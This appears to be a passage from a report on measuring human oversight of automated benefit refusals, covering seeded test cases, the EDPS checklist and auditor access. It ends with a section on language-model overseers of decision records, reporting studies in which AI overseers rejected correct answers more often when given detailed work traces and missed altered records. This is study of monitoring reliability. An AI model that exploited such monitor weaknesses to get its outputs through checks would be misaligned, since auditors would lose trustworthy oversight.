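where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. Two agencies with very different reviewers can therefore report the same figure.

| 2,000 refusals reviewed (illustrative) | Poor software, inattentive reviewers | Good software, attentive reviewers |
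|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 70% |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 56 |
| Right refusals wrongly changed (2%) | 34 | 38 |
| Override rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 274 | 62 |

EDPS (2025) describes a real case with almost the same rate, in which an external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing domestic violence risk, 95% of the time. Without an estimate of how often VioGén was wrong, that figure is consistent with either column.

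### Measuring reviewers with seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer, placed among real ones. Airports use seeded cases through Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that security staff are checking. Staff learn immediately whether they found or missed one. The EDPS recommends this system as a model.

The agency adds 200 seeded refusals to its reviewers' queue over four months, 80 of them wrong and 120 right. They cost €1,600 to review and leave the reviewers at about 85% of capacity. Reviewers catch 48 of the 80 errors, or 60%. The 95% interval is

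0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 80) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.11,

or about 49% to 71%. Even the low end is far above the 25% at which reviewing all refusals breaks even, if the false override rate is 2%.

The false override rate needs testing too. If reviewers wrongly change three of the 120 correct refusals, the measured rate is 2.5%. The simple formula doesn't work with so few events, and a more suitable one gives an interval of roughly 1% to 7%. At a catch rate of 49% and a false override rate of 7%, the reviews would lose the agency €4,800 a month, so the test hasn't yet shown that the reviews do more good than harm. The agency would learn more by adding a few hundred correct refusals to the test than by adding more errors, though test designers tend to concentrate on errors.

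The agency also cannot use these figures to rank its staff, because each of the four reviewers sees only 20 seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

The result also depends on which errors the test includes. Suppose reviewers catch 34 of the 40 errors about income and 14 of the 40 about illness, which is 60% of all 80. If three-quarters of real errors concern illness, the catch rate on real cases would be about 48%. The agency can correct for a known mix, but not for errors that nobody has discovered, because a test built from past appeals and audits leaves them out.

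### Fairness to reviewers and claimants

A seeded case deceives the reviewer who handles it. That seems acceptable if the agency tells its staff that test cases exist, explains how it will use the results, and doesn't discipline anyone over a few misses. Under the stricter condition in the EDPS's May 2026 checklist, organisations should inject anomalies only where the test doesn't harm the reviewers' performance or affect any individual.

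Tests can also affect real claimants. The agency must never leave a real wrong refusal uncorrected to see whether someone notices. Fictional claims must not trigger payments or queries to the tax authority. If the agency builds its tests from real files, it should remove names and change identifying details. Fictional claims also make real claimants wait longer, so a long queue is a good reason to postpone a test.

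Reviewers may learn to recognise test cases, for example because a seeded claim has no earlier correspondence or its payslip has the same layout as one in last month's test. If they recognise 40 of the 80 seeded errors and catch all of those, they need to catch only eight of the other 40 to score 60% on the test, although their real catch rate would be 20%. The agency can compare how long reviewers spend on seeded and real cases, and can check the test result by auditing a random sample of confirmed refusals. An audit of 300 should find about 20 wrong refusals if the true catch rate is 60%, and about 38 if it is 20%.

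Rewarding managers for a high catch rate gives them a reason to choose easy test cases, or to drop difficult ones afterwards. To prevent them from dropping cases, the agency can give an outside auditor a hash of the full list of cases and their answers before the test begins. Setting reviewers a target for overrides is worse. Suppose reviewers with a 20% catch rate change 94 refusals, and a manager demands 200 changes. If the reviewers pick the other 106 at random from the refusals they had confirmed, they correct about 13 errors and introduce 93 new ones, at a net cost of almost €32,000.

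### Comparing reviewers with and without the software

Seeded cases let the agency compare its reviewers with the software alone. The agency can also give the same 80 errors to other reviewers who don't see the software's output. Suppose these reviewers decide 64 correctly (80%), while those who see the output decide 48 correctly (60%). The gap of 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 34, would suggest that seeing the output leads reviewers to miss errors they could otherwise find. If both groups got only 48 right, a better screen would probably not help, and the agency should look at the reviewers' training or the information in the file.

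EDPS describes an experiment of this kind in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation, even though the explanation was meant to help them supervise the software. The researchers could measure this harm because some cases came without a recommendation.

The comparison should cover fairness as well as accuracy. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from software without this feature, and others saw none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An agency's reviewers could have an excellent catch rate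 and still let through the unfair decisions that suit their managers.

### The EDPS checklist in an auditor's hands

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and states that it isn't a formal compliance tool. Other organisations will probably use it too, so the table shows what an auditor could do with the completed answers to ten of its items.

| Checklist item | Evidence to ask for | Can an auditor verify it? |
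|---|---|---|
| The organisation records and analyses all overrides | Software outputs matched against final decisions and payments; reports of the analysis | Yes |
| Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift | Rosters and the times of reviews | Yes |
| The job description includes the power to override | The job description; decisions that reviewers actually changed | Yes |
| More than one person independently checks high-stakes decisions | Login records and copies of the screen, to see whether the second reviewer could see the first answer | Yes, if the agency kept the copies |
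| The organisation injects test anomalies and measures accuracy and speed | The list lodged beforehand, all answers and response times | Yes |
| It periodically tests reviewers without the software | Test cases, assignment method and results | Yes |
| It defines measures of oversight and reports them to management | Definitions, reports and the decisions managers took after reading them | Yes, but the checklist sets no minimum score |
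| Training prevents excessive trust in the system | Attendance lists; catch rates before and after | Attendance, yes; the effect only with a test |
| Reviewers can halt the system without risk of reprisal | The procedure, past halts, and the later appraisals of those who used it | Partly; if nobody has used it, this is a promise |
| The organisation treats oversight as a safeguard and not a formality | Budgets, and cases where managers accepted a delay because of a review | Largely a declaration |

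The agency could tick nearly all of these items with a catch rate of 20%, because the checklist covers whether an organisation measures error detection but doesn't set an acceptable level. That is reasonable for a self-assessment that has to suit many systems, but it means a completed checklist can't prove that oversight is effective, even if a supplier or minister presents it as proof.

The EDPS says in the document's introduction that a system is deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, and that it shouldn't go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. The agency's software gets 15% of its refusals wrong, so an auditor could fairly ask why it is refusing anyone, however good the reviewers are.

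### Independent audits and regulators' access

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a test produces observations under particular conditions, while an auditor judges whether all the evidence is sufficient for a specific claim and states the limits of that judgement. The agency's 48 out of 80 is a test result, and an auditor would ask who chose the 80 and whether the software has changed since the test.

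Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for auditors. With black-box access, an auditor can submit cases and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal values. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the organisation's own evaluations. This last kind matters most for human oversight, because the auditor can't learn from the model whether reviewers have workload targets or are discouraged from overriding its outputs. The auditor should also choose which reviews to inspect, because an agency that selects 50 itself will probably select good ones.

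An auditor who depends on the agency for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The EDPS cites a proposal by Laux to limit the terms of auditors and review panels or rotate them, and to have organisations publish the results when they test their human oversight. Publication seems more valuable, since other researchers could then find mistakes that a lenient auditor overlooked. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, would include reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character in the assessment. An auditor can test the first two, but judging character is more likely to be unfair to the reviewer than to help a claimant.

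Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities audit an organisation, gain access to its premises and order it to hand over information. Under the AI Act, certain deployers must also describe their human oversight and complaint procedures in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. Once this duty applies, an inspector can compare the review time a deployer promised, such as 12 minutes per case, with the recorded times.

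EDPS (2026) explains that, for AI in the EU's own institutions, the EDPS will take part both in assessing certain high-risk systems before use and in market surveillance afterwards. This gives the EDPS a lot of knowledge of a system, but it could also leave it investigating a fault in something it had approved.

### AI overseers that read the audit trail

When an agency produces 10,000 decision records a month, auditors can read only a small sample, so the agency may want a language model to read them all. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that detailed accounts of the work made some models reject correct answers. This differs from the common worry that a second AI system will accept whatever the first one writes about its own work.

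They gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as price and service. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and the customer reviews shown always included the one that revealed the error. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work, which they call a trace, and whether each customer review was labelled with the restaurant's name. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgements. The table gives the results for unlabelled reviews.

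| Trace shown to the overseer | Errors detected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed, one step per criterion | 100% | 60% |
| Detailed, with an extra claim to have rechecked a criterion | 100% | 60% |

The models could still tell right answers from wrong ones, but they needed less doubt to reject an answer. The increase in false alarms, where a model rejected a right answer, varied greatly. Between no trace and the last kind of trace, the rate rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its false alarms, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

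In about 60% of the false alarms, the model explained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labels removed this reason and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Even with labels, the trace still raised Qwen's false alarms from 25% to 65%, partly because Qwen treated anything the reviews didn't confirm as wrong.

These average rates would be unworkable for the agency. Of its 10,000 decisions, 9,300 are right, and the overseer would flag 3,627 of those when given no trace and 5,580 when given a detailed one, but the agency's four reviewers can check only 2,400 cases. The detailed trace would help the overseer find about ten more of the 700 errors, worth €4,000, but checking the extra false alarms would cost €15,600.

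The experiment covered a small set of restaurant tasks, included no human overseers, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Its detection rates are also a best case, because the evidence of the error was always visible. Dai and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which someone had removed, changed or invented one item in a record. Of their three AI readers, the one that best distinguished altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

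An ordinary program can search for missing or invented entries by comparing the agency's records with the printer's and the bank's. If the agency also uses a language model, it should give the model each input with its source, such as "€1,650, tax file, October", and leave out the first system's description of how carefully it checked the inputs. The agency should test the model on a separate set of seeded cases, including several hundred correct decisions, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the version.
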